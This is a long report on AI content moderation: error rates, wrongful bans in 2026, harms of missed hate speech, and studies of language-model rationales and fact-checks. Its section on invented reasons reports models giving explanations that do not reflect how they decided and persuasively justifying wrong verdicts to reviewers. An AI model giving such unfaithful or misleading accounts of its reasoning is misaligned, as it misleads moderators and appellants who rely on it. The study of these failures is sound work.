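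TikTok's apparent error rate varies with the measure used. In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide and reinstated 8.4 million, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Reinstatements equal 4.8% of removals, twice the error rate implied by TikTok's EU accuracy figure for overlapping months. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the worldwide figure includes removals by human moderators and covers countries outside the EU.

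### Disputes decided outside the platforms

Out-of-court dispute bodies avoid one weakness of internal appeals, because the reviewer doesn't work for the platform. One such body is Appeals Centre Europe, which checks whether a decision followed the platform's own policies. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026:

| Hate-speech disputes in which it reviewed the content | Decisions | Platform overturned |
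|---|---|---|
| Platform had removed the post | 77 | 45% |
| Platform had left the post up | 1,433 | 70% |

For posts left up, the rate ranged from 58% on YouTube to 83% on TikTok. The centre ruled against platforms more often for missing hate than for removing harmless posts, which suggests missed hate is a serious problem in the cases people bring to it.

These percentages are not error rates either. The 45% is based on only 77 decisions, so the interval around it runs from about 35% to 57%. The disputes are also not a random sample, because people who take one this far have usually already failed to persuade the platform and still think they are right. Three campaign groups brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about content left up, and they had good reason to choose clear violations. The centre found against the platform in 84% of the cases from one of them, the Slovak group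 digiQ.

Users won 88% of the centre's roughly 10,300 decisions on all subjects, but this includes the 72% of decisions in which the user won by default because the platform did not supply the content. In the cases that the centre reviewed, users won 59% of the time.

### Why the figures cannot be compared

Each percentage answers a different question:

| Figure | What it is a share of | Who judged the decision |
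|---|---|---|
| Meta: around 91% correct on Facebook | Removals worldwide, by people and machines | Meta's annotators, on a sample |
| Meta: 4.1% overturned | Automated actions on Facebook and Instagram in the EU | Meta, when it reversed an action |
| TikTok: 97.6% correct | Automated decisions in the EU | TikTok, by an unclear method |
| Appeals Centre Europe: 45% overturned | Disputed hate-speech removals whose content it reviewed | Outside reviewers |

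The error rates for TikTok (2.4% of decisions) and Facebook (around 9%) are not directly comparable, because TikTok's figure leaves out decisions made by people and the two companies enforce different rules on different kinds of content. Only the last row is about hate speech, and it covers only the removals that users disputed and the platforms supplied for review.

None of the four figures measures recall. A platform could improve all of them by removing only the most blatant posts, even if that left far more hate online.

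## What do wrongful removals do to the people affected?

A wrongful removal can make someone lose an audience or a business, and can also discourage people who only see it happen. The best-controlled evidence is about people who describe racism they have experienced. Hate speech that a platform misses also harms people, often members of the same groups.

### People who describe racism

The woman who reported that a stranger had called her sister a slur was sharing her family's experience of racism. In *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online*, Lee, Gligoric and colleagues (2024) studied similar posts on a neighbourhood-based social network. They ran real posts through five widely used moderation algorithms from major online platforms, including the latest language models at the time. The algorithms disproportionately flagged posts as toxic when users described being targets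 of racism.

Human users also flagged these posts for removal disproportionately often. A platform that relied on user reports instead of a model would still have the problem, and a model trained on those reports might reproduce the same disparity.

The algorithms assessed toxicity, so the study doesn't give a false-positive rate for a hate-speech policy. But there is no reason for a policy against attacks on protected groups to cover someone's account of being attacked.

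In a follow-up experiment by Lee and colleagues, just seeing such posts suppressed made Black Americans view the community, and their own place in it, more negatively. Error rates don't capture this effect, because a wrongful removal counts as one error however many people see it. But the effect depends on people noticing the removal, and on many platforms a removed post simply disappears. The experiment also measured attitudes, which may not predict whether people post less or leave.

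Lee and colleagues then tried presenting the community guidelines differently, which made people across the political spectrum less likely to silence accounts of racism. Some people had probably been flagging these posts because of how they understood the rules, rather than out of hostility to the writers. This result is about people, so it doesn't show that rewording a language model's prompt would have the same effect.

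### Which groups report the most removals?

Among the social media users surveyed for *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson et al., 2021), conservatives, transgender people and Black people reported more removals of posts and accounts than other respondents did. The removed posts that conservatives described often broke the platform's rules, for example by spreading misinformation or hate speech. Transgender and Black respondents more often described losing permitted or borderline posts about their identity or about racism.

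A high removal rate is therefore poor evidence of wrongful removal unless someone checks the removed posts. The survey relied on people's own descriptions, and it predates moderation by large language models.

Users may not know that a platform has acted on their posts. *Shadowbanning*, from the University of Michigan, reports that members of some marginalised groups say platforms restrict the visibility of their posts, while major platforms deny the practice or distance themselves from it. The suspicion is reasonable in general, since Meta's own EU report lists tens of thousands of demotions for hateful conduct. But a post can also get few views because few people find it interesting, and its writer usually can't tell which happened.

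### What people do after a removal

When moderators explain a removal, the user's later posts seem less likely to be removed. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert found this effect in an analysis of 32 million Reddit posts. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators. The study is observational and predates language-model moderation.

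That drop is good news if the original removals were correct, but if they were wrongful, it could mean that people had learned to avoid a harmless subject.

Other users still write about the same subject but change their wording. Kendra Calhoun, an anthropologist who studies language on social media, called this "linguistic self-censorship" in an interview with the University of Illinois. She says TikTok sometimes deletes or suppresses posts that mention suicide, race, gender or sexuality, and that this disproportionately affects users who are already marginalised. They respond with creative spellings and substitute words, such as "unalive" for "kill".

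Coded spelling lets people keep talking, but someone searching for help under the ordinary word may not find the post. People who write hate speech also misspell words to avoid detection, so a classifier trained to catch altered spellings may start flagging people who use them to avoid wrongful flags.

Self-censorship can make a platform's figures look better. Suppose 1,000 people each write one harmless post a month about racism, and the classifier wrongly removes 50 of the posts, or 5%. Each of the 50 people affected stops writing about racism, as do two of their friends in the group, so 150 people stop and only 850 posts appear the next month. The classifier wrongly removes about 43 of those. The number of wrongful removals has fallen by about 15%, although the false-positive rate is still 5%.

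### Wrongful bans and suspensions in 2026

Several large platforms wrongly restricted accounts in 2026. These incidents show how a serious penalty can affect people, but none of the companies' explanations involves a hate-speech classifier.

| Account | Rule or cause given | Duration and remedy | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,200 Discord users | False image matches and a software bug | Some bans dated from May; Discord had lifted all of them by early July | Apologised |
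| An English-teaching business on Facebook and Instagram | Fraud and deception | Meta rejected the appeal after a week | Older tools had made the ban |
| JuneteenthNY, a community group | Child exploitation material | Appeals failed until a newspaper intervened | Older tools had made the ban |
| Lula's presidential campaign in Brazil | Unspecified rule on advertising | Brief; Meta lifted the restriction after an appeal | Denied political bias |
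| No Kings, a US protest coalition | Protection against automated access | About 90 minutes offline, and over three hours without posting | Apologised |
| Latinos Con Angie, a US Senate campaign page | Account integrity | Back online by the next morning | Blamed an error in its systems |

Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, compares uploaded images with known child sexual abuse material. A person is supposed to review any image that resembles this material before Discord acts against the account, but a bug turned temporary upload restrictions into bans, according to AI Incident Database's *Discord users*. Users stayed banned even when human reviewers had cleared their images, as Dellinger (2026) explains in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*. About 200 users lost their accounts in one weekend over images with grids, such as chessboards and inventories in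 the game Minecraft. The other 8,000 or so lost theirs over other harmless images they had posted since May, according to the apology from Discord's technology chief in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*.

Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, according to Windows Central, so the bans affected about one in 24,000. Discord permanently suspended at least one of the banned users for child abuse material, over what the user said was a Minecraft screenshot.

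### Meta's account bans

Camille Hanson and her husband ran a teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion. It rejected Hanson's appeal and told her she could not request another review, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on New York Times reporting.

Constantin says the appeal was automated. If it was, the decision seems to conflict with Meta's promise to keep people in charge of final decisions on disabled accounts, and with the EU's ban on fully automated decisions about complaints.

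Athenia Rodney, who had run JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts after hackers seized them. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, without success. If the hackers had posted illegal images, the classifier could have been right about the content while Meta punished the wrong person. An audit of the images alone would count that as a correct decision.

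Meta says its older tools banned all five accounts the Times asked about, and that its new ones make fewer mistakes than human reviewers. The cases are therefore weak evidence about Meta's newer language models. They are better evidence about its appeals process, which failed to correct the mistakes, regardless of which tool made them. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have human reviewers handle appeals. The petition is a sign of widespread discontent, but it doesn't measure how many bans were wrong.

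### Suspensions before the US midterms

On October 17, 2026, No Kings, a movement opposed to President Trump, held events across the United States to encourage early voting. Its Instagram account went offline at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time and returned about 90 minutes later, but organisers could not post until after 5 p.m. (Legum, 2026, *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*).

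That evening, Meta spokesperson Andy Stone blamed automated systems that react to very frequent posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, he said the trigger was a tool that used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to read profiles, posts and hashtags. The tool's requests came in sudden bursts that "resembled automated bot traffic", according to the statement quoted in *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension* (Torff, 2026).

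Under either explanation, Meta's systems reacted to how often the account did something, not to what it said, so a more accurate hate-speech classifier would not have prevented the suspension. The coalition also received reports that posts about No Kings and early voting were restricted elsewhere on Meta's platforms, and the bot explanation for one account doesn't explain those restrictions.

A week before the election, Meta suspended an Instagram page that Angie Nixon, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Florida, used to reach Latino voters. Her campaign was posting from a rally at the time. Meta told her that the account or its activity broke its rules on "account integrity", and gave her until April 2027, more than five months after the vote, to appeal (Carbonaro, 2026, *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally*). Meta later blamed an automated error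 (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*).

### The election in Brazil

The Brazilian dispute involved many more alleged errors. On September 23, Meta briefly stopped President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign page from running political ads. *On Eve of Brazil Elections, Meta Content Moderation Decisions Raise Questions* (Martins, 2026) reports that Meta said some of the page's activities broke its rules, without specifying either the activities or the rules. The same day, Meta took down the Instagram profile *Revelando Brasil*, which had just published a viral video about alleged links between Lula's opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, and political scandals. Meta reversed both decisions.

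On October 10, Lula's campaign accused Meta before Brazil's Superior Electoral Court of favouring Bolsonaro. Its examples, in that complaint and later filings, included comments whose meaning Meta's automatic translation had reversed. "Flávio futuro presidiário!!" means "Flávio, future prisoner!!", but Meta rendered it as "Flávio future president!!" Nobody was punished and no comment was removed because of this error, but it made a critic look like a supporter. A moderation system given only the translation could make further mistakes, because an insult would look like praise.

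The court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or face a fine of 500,000 reais a day, about $98,000. Meta's reply listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on a presidential campaign's advertising account. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. Bolsonaro's campaign then joined the case and said Meta had treated it unfairly too.

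Two pieces of evidence support Lula's complaint. According to the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo, Meta employees acknowledged in internal messages that his accounts faced restrictions that Bolsonaro's did not. Wallace reports that electoral prosecutors also argued that differences in the errors between candidates undermined Meta's explanation. But unequal results don't establish intent. A faulty system could affect one campaign more because of how often it posts or advertises.

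Reports from ordinary users are harder to interpret. The campaign group CTRL+Z collected more than 1,100 reports of bans, restrictions and sudden drops in reach, over 90% of them from Lula's supporters. In *Meta Moderation Failures Loom Over Brazil’s Runoff Presidential Election*, Dias (2026), who co-founded and directs the group, treats them as evidence of serious failures, including Meta's labelling of activists' posts as terrorism or child abuse material. People chose whether to respond, so Lula's supporters would have supplied 90% of the reports even if Meta had restricted both sides equally, provided they were nine times as likely to send one.

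Lula won the runoff on October 25 with 51.8% of the valid votes. Nobody knows what the margin would have been without the restrictions, so his victory doesn't show that they were harmless. In early November, the court had not yet decided whether to fine Meta. Federal prosecutors had also filed a civil suit in October, which was another possible remedy. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found "recurring failures" in the company's handling of election content in both Brazil and the United States, according to La Nación's *Consejo asesor de Meta reconoce ‘fallos recurrentes’ en moderación de contenidos electorales*.

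### Why the same error can cost very different amounts

The harm from a wrongful flag depends heavily on the penalty. Because of the bug, Discord banned users whose images were falsely matched, when it should only have delayed them while someone checked the image. The image matching would have produced false matches even without the bug.

A system that makes fewer errors can do more harm if its penalties last longer. If a platform wrongly holds 1,000 posts for an hour each, its users lose 1,000 hours in total. If it wrongly suspends ten accounts for 30 days each, they lose 7,200 hours and access to everything else on those accounts.

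The timing of a suspension matters most when the content has a deadline. A ten-hour suspension takes up about 0.5% of the last 90 days of a campaign, but about 6% of the last week. Even the 6% figure understates the harm to No Kings, because directions to an afternoon protest are useless by evening. The organisers will have missed the people they were trying to reach, even if an appeal later restores the account.

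The more followers an account has, the more other people a wrongful ban affects. Banning one account with a million followers cuts off as many people as banning 10,000 accounts with 100 followers each, but it counts as only one error in the false-positive rate. Follower count is a poor measure of the harm to the account holder, however. Someone with 100 followers may lose contact with distant relatives, while a celebrity may have other ways to reach the public.

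People with large audiences can also get mistakes corrected more easily. Lula's campaign had lawyers and a court that could threaten daily fines, and Nixon could complain publicly to Meta in the last week of a Senate race. Rodney needed a newspaper's help to get a correction. The same mistake may last much longer for a user who can't get help from a court or a reporter.

These differences apply to hate-speech flags too. Hiding the woman's post about the bus for an hour would probably do little harm. Suspending her account for hateful conduct would cut her off from people who might support her and accuse her of the behaviour she was condemning.

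### The harm from hate that stays up

Missed hate speech harms the people it targets and people who see it aimed at others in their group. *Identifying online racism*, a study of Black adolescents, distinguishes individual online racial discrimination, such as receiving a racist threat, from vicarious discrimination, or seeing others subjected to racial hostility. A single missed post can cause both kinds, and any number of people may see it.

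Young Black people who see other Black people attacked online have a higher risk of depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder and substance use disorder, according to research cited in *A review of the impact of structural racism on lived experiences* (2025). The review argues that chronic exposure repeatedly activates the body's stress responses and gradually wears down mind and body.

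*Social media use, online racism, and mental health among Black Emerging Adults* (2026) suggests that exposure to racism could help explain the link between social media use and poorer mental health. The risk of exposure differed by platform, and the researchers single out Reddit, Twitter and TikTok. *Online racism, online mental health engagement, depression, and suicide risk* (2026) cites earlier findings that Black and Asian American young adults reported depressive symptoms and suicidal thoughts after experiencing racism online.

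These associations don't show how much of the distress is caused by online racism. People who already have suicidal thoughts may spend more time online, where they would also see more racism, according to the 2026 study of suicide risk. The studies also use broad definitions of online racism, which can include subtle bias and videos of police violence. A hate-speech classifier would not be expected to remove such content, so even perfect recall would not eliminate the harm the studies measure.

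Hate can also silence people. *Exposure to Online Hateful Content and Users' Engagement* (2024) describes an experiment in Romania that tested whether seeing hateful Facebook content about Roma people changed people's willingness to oppose the hate or add to it. The experiment varied how hateful the content was and whether the comments beneath it were positive or negative. The paper describes the result as a silencing effect. If people who would have objected stay quiet, the target sees the attack but not their support.

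The strongest evidence of harm offline comes from Germany. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Müller and Schwarz found that anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook predicted crimes against refugees, particularly in towns where more people used social media. They used internet and Facebook outages to test whether the link was causal, because an outage interrupts exposure without changing the town's politics. Their results suggest that social media helped spread the violence, but don't show how many crimes a classifier with better recall would have prevented.

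Removing hate seems to reduce later hate on the same platform. *X under Musk's leadership* cites an analysis of Reddit in which overall hate speech fell after the site banned hateful communities. Another analysis found that after Twitter removed prominent users who regularly posted offensive speech, their followers posted less toxic content. Both cases involved deliberate bans of communities or well-known accounts, so they provide little evidence about automated decisions on single posts. Some of the people affected may also have continued elsewhere.

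These harms can't be compared with those of wrongful removals on a common scale, because Lee and colleagues measured how people felt about a community, the health studies measured symptoms, and Müller and Schwarz counted crimes. Both kinds of error can also harm the same person. For example, a Black user can lose a post about racism to a wrongful flag and then find that the racist replies to it are still online.

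## What happens when a moderating model invents reasons or facts?

A language model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong verdict as easily as for a right one, and experiments show such explanations change people's minds. A moderator who reads one may confirm a wrongful flag, and a reader who sees a false fact-check may stop believing a true story. Much less evidence shows that hate-speech classifiers themselves spread misinformation, and most of it comes from studies of fact-checks and warning labels.

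### Four failures on one post

A model could fail in four ways on the post by the woman who reported that a stranger had called her sister an anti-Muslim slur:

| Failure | Example of the output | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | "Hateful" | Apply the policy to the post |
| Rationale that misdescribes the post | "The writer calls her sister a slur" | Compare the rationale with the post |
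| Rationale that did not drive the decision | "The writer says that some people should be ashamed" | Delete that sentence and see whether the verdict changes |
| False statement about the world | "The bus company has proved that this never happened" | Check other sources |

A model can give a false reason for a correct label, and nobody may notice because few people ask why a platform left their post alone.

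A stated reason that did not cause the decision is the hardest failure to spot, because it may describe the post accurately. The woman did write that some people should be ashamed. But if the model flags any post containing the slur, she could delete that sentence, repost and get another flag.

### Is the stated reason the real one?

Researchers distinguish a rationale's plausibility, which is how well it matches the reasons people give, from its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects the way the model reached its decision. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both for classifiers that highlight words to explain each verdict.

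They tested faithfulness by changing the post. Suppose a model gives a post a 0.9 probability of being hateful. If deleting the words highlighted as the rationale lowers this to 0.3, the rationale's comprehensiveness is the drop of 0.6. A large drop suggests that the model relied on those words. If keeping only the highlighted words lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.85, the rationale's sufficiency is the drop of 0.05. A small drop suggests that those words were enough.

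Two of their English models had nearly the same accuracy, 70.4% and 69.6%, but their highlights scored 0.14 and 0.54 for agreement with those of human annotators, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model with lower agreement did slightly better on comprehensiveness (0.48 versus 0.42) and slightly worse on sufficiency. A sensible-looking rationale is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier decided.

People don't fully agree on reasons either. In the English dataset, annotators' agreement was 0.42 on the labels and 0.49 on the highlighted words, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a Portuguese dataset labelled by two experts, it was 0.75 on the labels and 0.62 on the words.

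These were BERT models, which are much smaller than current language models and produce highlights rather than sentences. Written rationales are harder to test because they can't be deleted from the post. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) instead asked models for their reasons, then prompted them again to check whether their answers stayed consistent with those reasons. The explanations were highly plausible, but only one of the models tested, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, gave consistent answers. Inconsistency doesn't prove that the original reason was false, but it makes the explanation a poor guide to how the model will treat the next post.

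### What a false reason does to a reviewer

Platforms give moderators model-written explanations mainly to make their decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent, according to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026). But moderators may also accept bad explanations.

Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, tested this with 100 tweets and 2,400 American participants. They told GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to explain why each tweet was hateful, and separately why it was not. Some prompts asked for a direct answer and others for step-by-step reasoning. Participants then rated how hateful the tweets were, from 1 to 5:

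| Explanation shown | Harmless tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Direct, says hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Direct, says not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Direct, both side by side | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Step-by-step, says hateful | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| Step-by-step, says not hateful | 2.69 | 3.81 |
| Step-by-step, both side by side | 3.13 | 4.11 |

A direct explanation for the wrong label raised the average hatefulness rating of harmless tweets by 0.48 and lowered it for hateful tweets by 0.39. False explanations can therefore lead reviewers to confirm wrongful flags and to clear hateful tweets.

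For harmless tweets, participants found the direct argument that the tweet was hateful more persuasive than the argument that it was not (3.37 versus 3.03 out of 5). The researchers attribute this to the slurs or swear words in many of these tweets, which made it hard for GPT-3 to argue that they were harmless. Posts containing such words are also the ones that classifiers most often flag by mistake.

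One tweet suggested that Twitter should ban Nazis before worrying about the writer's own tweets. Two of three participants who saw it without an explanation rated it not hateful. In GPT-3's explanation, the tweet was hateful because it "downplays the severity of Nazi ideology", which gets its meaning backwards. Two of the three participants who read this explanation rated the tweet hateful.

Wang, Hee and colleagues report that the explanations led people to misjudge about 20% of the tweets. That figure is probably too high. They counted a tweet as misjudged when the majority verdict of three people who saw an explanation differed from that of three other people who saw none. Half of the tweets had divided the original annotators, so two groups without explanations would sometimes have disagreed too. The shifts in the average ratings are better evidence, because the researchers tested whether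 they could be due to chance.

Showing both arguments side by side barely changed the average ratings. The direct versions still changed many verdicts, while the step-by-step versions changed fewer. But the step-by-step pairs averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 participants who got them did not scroll down to read everything. A moderator reviewing a hundred posts an hour might also leave some of the text unread.

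The participants were not trained moderators, and the researchers told GPT-3 which label to defend. A platform does much the same when it asks a model to justify an existing flag. Newer models may write fewer absurd justifications, but the bad ones could be harder to recognize.

Similar risks appear when people use models to check facts. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues) compared model explanations with search engines in an experiment with 80 crowdworkers. The explanations helped people verify claims, except when the explanations were convincingly wrong.

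Human review can still improve accuracy a lot when models disagree. In *LLM-C3MOD* (2025), three GPT-4o agents classified 171 Korean posts and sent the 28 they disagreed on to human moderators. The moderators reached 75% accuracy, compared with 43% for GPT-4o alone. But the agents were also wrong about 31 of the 143 posts they agreed on, which no human reviewed.

### What it does to an appellant

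No experiment seems to have tested how false rationales affect people who appeal, but they probably lead people to argue against the wrong thing. If the slur triggered the flag but the woman's statement of reasons says that she insulted her sister, she will probably explain that she and her sister get on well. She would need to point out instead that the policy allows people to quote slurs to condemn them.

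An invented rationale could also mislead the reviewer. Someone who reads "the writer calls her sister a slur" before reading the post may take the writer's appeal as an excuse. A platform could reduce this risk by having the reviewer judge the post before seeing the rationale, but it would lose some of the time the rationale was meant to save.

### When a fact-check is wrong

The best-known experiment on false statements by language models concerns news, not hate speech. For *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023, published in PNAS in 2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues recruited 2,159 people in the United States. Each saw the same 40 real political headlines, half true and half false, with equal numbers favouring each party. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another whether they would share it.

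Within each group, some people saw only the headlines, some also saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5, and some could click to see one. The researchers later added people who saw fact-checks written by humans.

| | ChatGPT said true | ChatGPT said false | ChatGPT was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20 true headlines** | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| **20 false headlines** | 0 | 18 | 2 |

ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. The researchers measured this ability as discernment:

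discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed

People who had to see ChatGPT's fact-checks scored 4.5 percentage points lower on discernment than people who saw none, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −10.0 to 0.9, so there may have been no effect. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points.

The average hides two harmful effects. Belief in the true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points (interval 6.9 to 18.7). Belief in the false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points (1.7 to 16.4), perhaps because people took "it is possible" as mild support. People also became 9.8 points more willing to share those headlines. But they were also 11.1 points more willing to share the true headlines that ChatGPT correctly called true.

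Weighting the two effects on belief by the number of headlines shows how much they contribute to the fall in discernment:

−12.75 × 4/20 − 9.12 × 2/20 ≈ −3.5 points

That is most of the 4.5-point drop. If each mistake has the same effect, a model that was never unsure and wrongly called only one of the 20 true headlines false would lower discernment by about 0.6 points through its mistakes. Any benefit from its correct answers might easily outweigh that.

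The result for uncertain answers rests on only two headlines, and the researchers did not predict either harmful effect. The comparison with human fact-checks is also imperfect. The researchers collected responses to the human fact-checks about a year later, and those fact-checks gave clear verdicts and commented on the publisher's reputation. Most of the benefit from human fact-checks came from a 15.6-point rise in belief in true headlines, and ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines.

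### Newer models

The experiment used ChatGPT 3.5, which is very old by the standards of late 2026, and DeVerna told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that the version was outdated. Its uncertain answers in particular may no longer be typical. The Decoder reported that chatbots declined to answer 31% of questions about false news claims in August 2024 but none a year later. Answering every question removes one source of harm but could add another, because a model may confidently repeat a falsehood.

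The closest newer study to a replication had a more encouraging result. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 1,592 people in the United States. Fact-checks by language models made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When the researchers disclosed which model had written the fact-check, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to fact-checks by Grok, the chatbot built into X (formerly Twitter), but not to those by Perplexity, an AI search engine.

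This is consistent with the earlier finding that wrong fact-checks mislead people. A model that is usually right can improve beliefs on average, while people who see one of its mistakes end up worse informed. Other research suggests that models can persuade people of both true and false claims. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants who got a bot's personalised replies moved towards the truth by 0.35 points on the study's scale, compared with 0.10 in the control group. But when Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, told GPT-4o to argue for a conspiracy theory, its arguments raised belief about as much as its debunking lowered it. A later correction undid the effect.

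The harm therefore depends mainly on how often the models are wrong, and estimates vary with the test. A later paper by DeVerna and colleagues, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), tested 15 models on thousands of claims rated by the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. Standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 on macro-F1, reasoning barely helped, and web search helped moderately. The test is demanding because a model must choose among six ratings, so calling a "mostly true" claim "half true" counts as a mistake.

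GPT-4o scored 0.90 when given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. Those summaries included PolitiFact's verdict, so the result shows that models can find and repeat a human fact-check, not that they can produce one. The score is weak evidence of how well they would check breaking news, for which no fact-check exists yet.

Tests of more recent chatbots have had mixed results. In January 2026, 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), but that audit used only ten claims. In August, chatbots did well on 30 questions that the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR, 2026).

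### Grok's mistakes

Users on X can tag Grok under a post to ask whether the post is true, and Grok replies publicly, usually within seconds. Renault and colleagues counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025.

In 2025, Grok led to a false claim that the American news channel MSNBC had passed off footage from 2017 as a current protest. That's Nonsense, a small fact-checking site, compared the two events and showed that the footage was from 2025. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) documents Grok's difficulties with fact-checking that June, when old war images and AI-generated footage of strikes were circulating widely.

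Other chatbots have the same problem as Grok. In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about claims it was about to debunk. It found that chatbots wrongly said footage came from Iran or Israel and that a fake council poster was official. Full Fact concluded that chatbots are not a foolproof way to check claims, especially during breaking news.

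Such examples show what kinds of mistakes occur, but not how often. Renault and colleagues found that, on a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The human fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time, so Grok's rate was 9.5 percentage points below theirs. Versions of Grok that developers can access directly did better than the public bot.

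Readers often can't check Grok's answers easily. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, analysed requests made in January and February 2026 and found that 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked to a source, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence. To see whether Grok agreed or disagreed with everything, they gave Perplexity a sample of the same posts. Where Perplexity could reach a verdict, it matched 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. The two systems could share some mistakes, so these figures aren't accuracy rates.

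### AI-written Community Notes

Community Notes, X's other fact-checking system, has a safeguard that Grok's replies lack. Volunteers propose short notes that add context to a post and rate each other's proposals. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes, but humans still rate them.

AI now writes a large share of the notes that X displays. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the Community Notes programme, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that X's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes rated helpful in June 2026. AI wrote all the notes on 42% of the posts that had a helpful note. The daily number of helpful notes was 86% higher in September 2026 than before AI writers joined.

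Some of that growth may be a recovery from an earlier drop. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a working paper by Zhou and Hou which found that in the three months after Grok's launch on X, the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below what earlier trends predicted. Users may have been asking Grok instead.

An independent field test suggests that the AI notes are good. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI note writer that used Grok for research and GPT-5-mini for the text, and published 1,614 of its notes over three months. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using more than 108,000 ratings. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes higher on average, though the advantage was smallest among right-leaning raters. Raters were also more likely to say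 that the AI notes cited good sources.

13% of the AI notes reached the public, compared with 18% of the human ones. This may be because X let AI writers work on a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually arrived later and got fewer ratings.

When raters were not fully satisfied, they called 24.0% of the AI notes and 22.6% of the human notes incorrect, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were much more likely to call an AI note unnecessary than a human one (36.6% versus 25.7%). Often the writer had taken a joke, satire or an opinion literally, much as hate-speech classifiers misread irony.

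There is good evidence that Community Notes slow the spread of misleading posts. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another that found a 62% average reduction in spread. But both studies predate AI-written notes. If readers found AI notes as convincing as human ones, they would probably work about as well, and they might work better if they appeared sooner.

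A helpful rating does not prove accuracy. Requiring agreement across political divides should stop many partisan errors, but a fluently written mistake that appeals to both sides could still get through, just as GPT-3's false explanations persuaded many readers.

### Three routes from moderation errors to misinformation

A moderation system could make people less well informed by removing true posts, making the remaining falsehoods look credible, or leading people to distrust accurate information. The only direct evidence for hate-speech classifiers is that they flag some true posts and corrections. In all three cases, the effect on people's beliefs is an inference.

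Corrections can be wrongly flagged because they often repeat the claim they oppose. Suppose a rumour says that a refugee attacked a baker, and a neighbour quotes it, slur included, before linking to a police statement that clears him. A classifier that flags the quotation would remove the correction with it. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, the study of one day of Twitter, did not measure how much true information such mistakes would remove.

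Removing some corrections doesn't necessarily leave readers worse off, because the same classifier also removes many of the original attacks. In the counterspeech test by Gligorić and colleagues, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies and missed 20% of the hateful statements. If the two errors were independent, GPT-4 would get both right in about 73 of every 100 pairs, and would remove the reply but leave the hateful statement up in about 2. This misleading outcome is uncommon at these rates, though one widely shared rumour could still do a lot of damage.

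The second route is the "implied truth effect". In experiments by Pennycook and colleagues in 2020, which Wack and Warren cite, putting warning labels on some false headlines made people think that the unlabelled headlines were more accurate. Some of this is reasonable. Suppose half of all headlines are false, and fact-checkers label a share r of the false ones and none of the true ones. Then

share of unlabelled headlines that are false = (1 − r) ÷ (2 − r)

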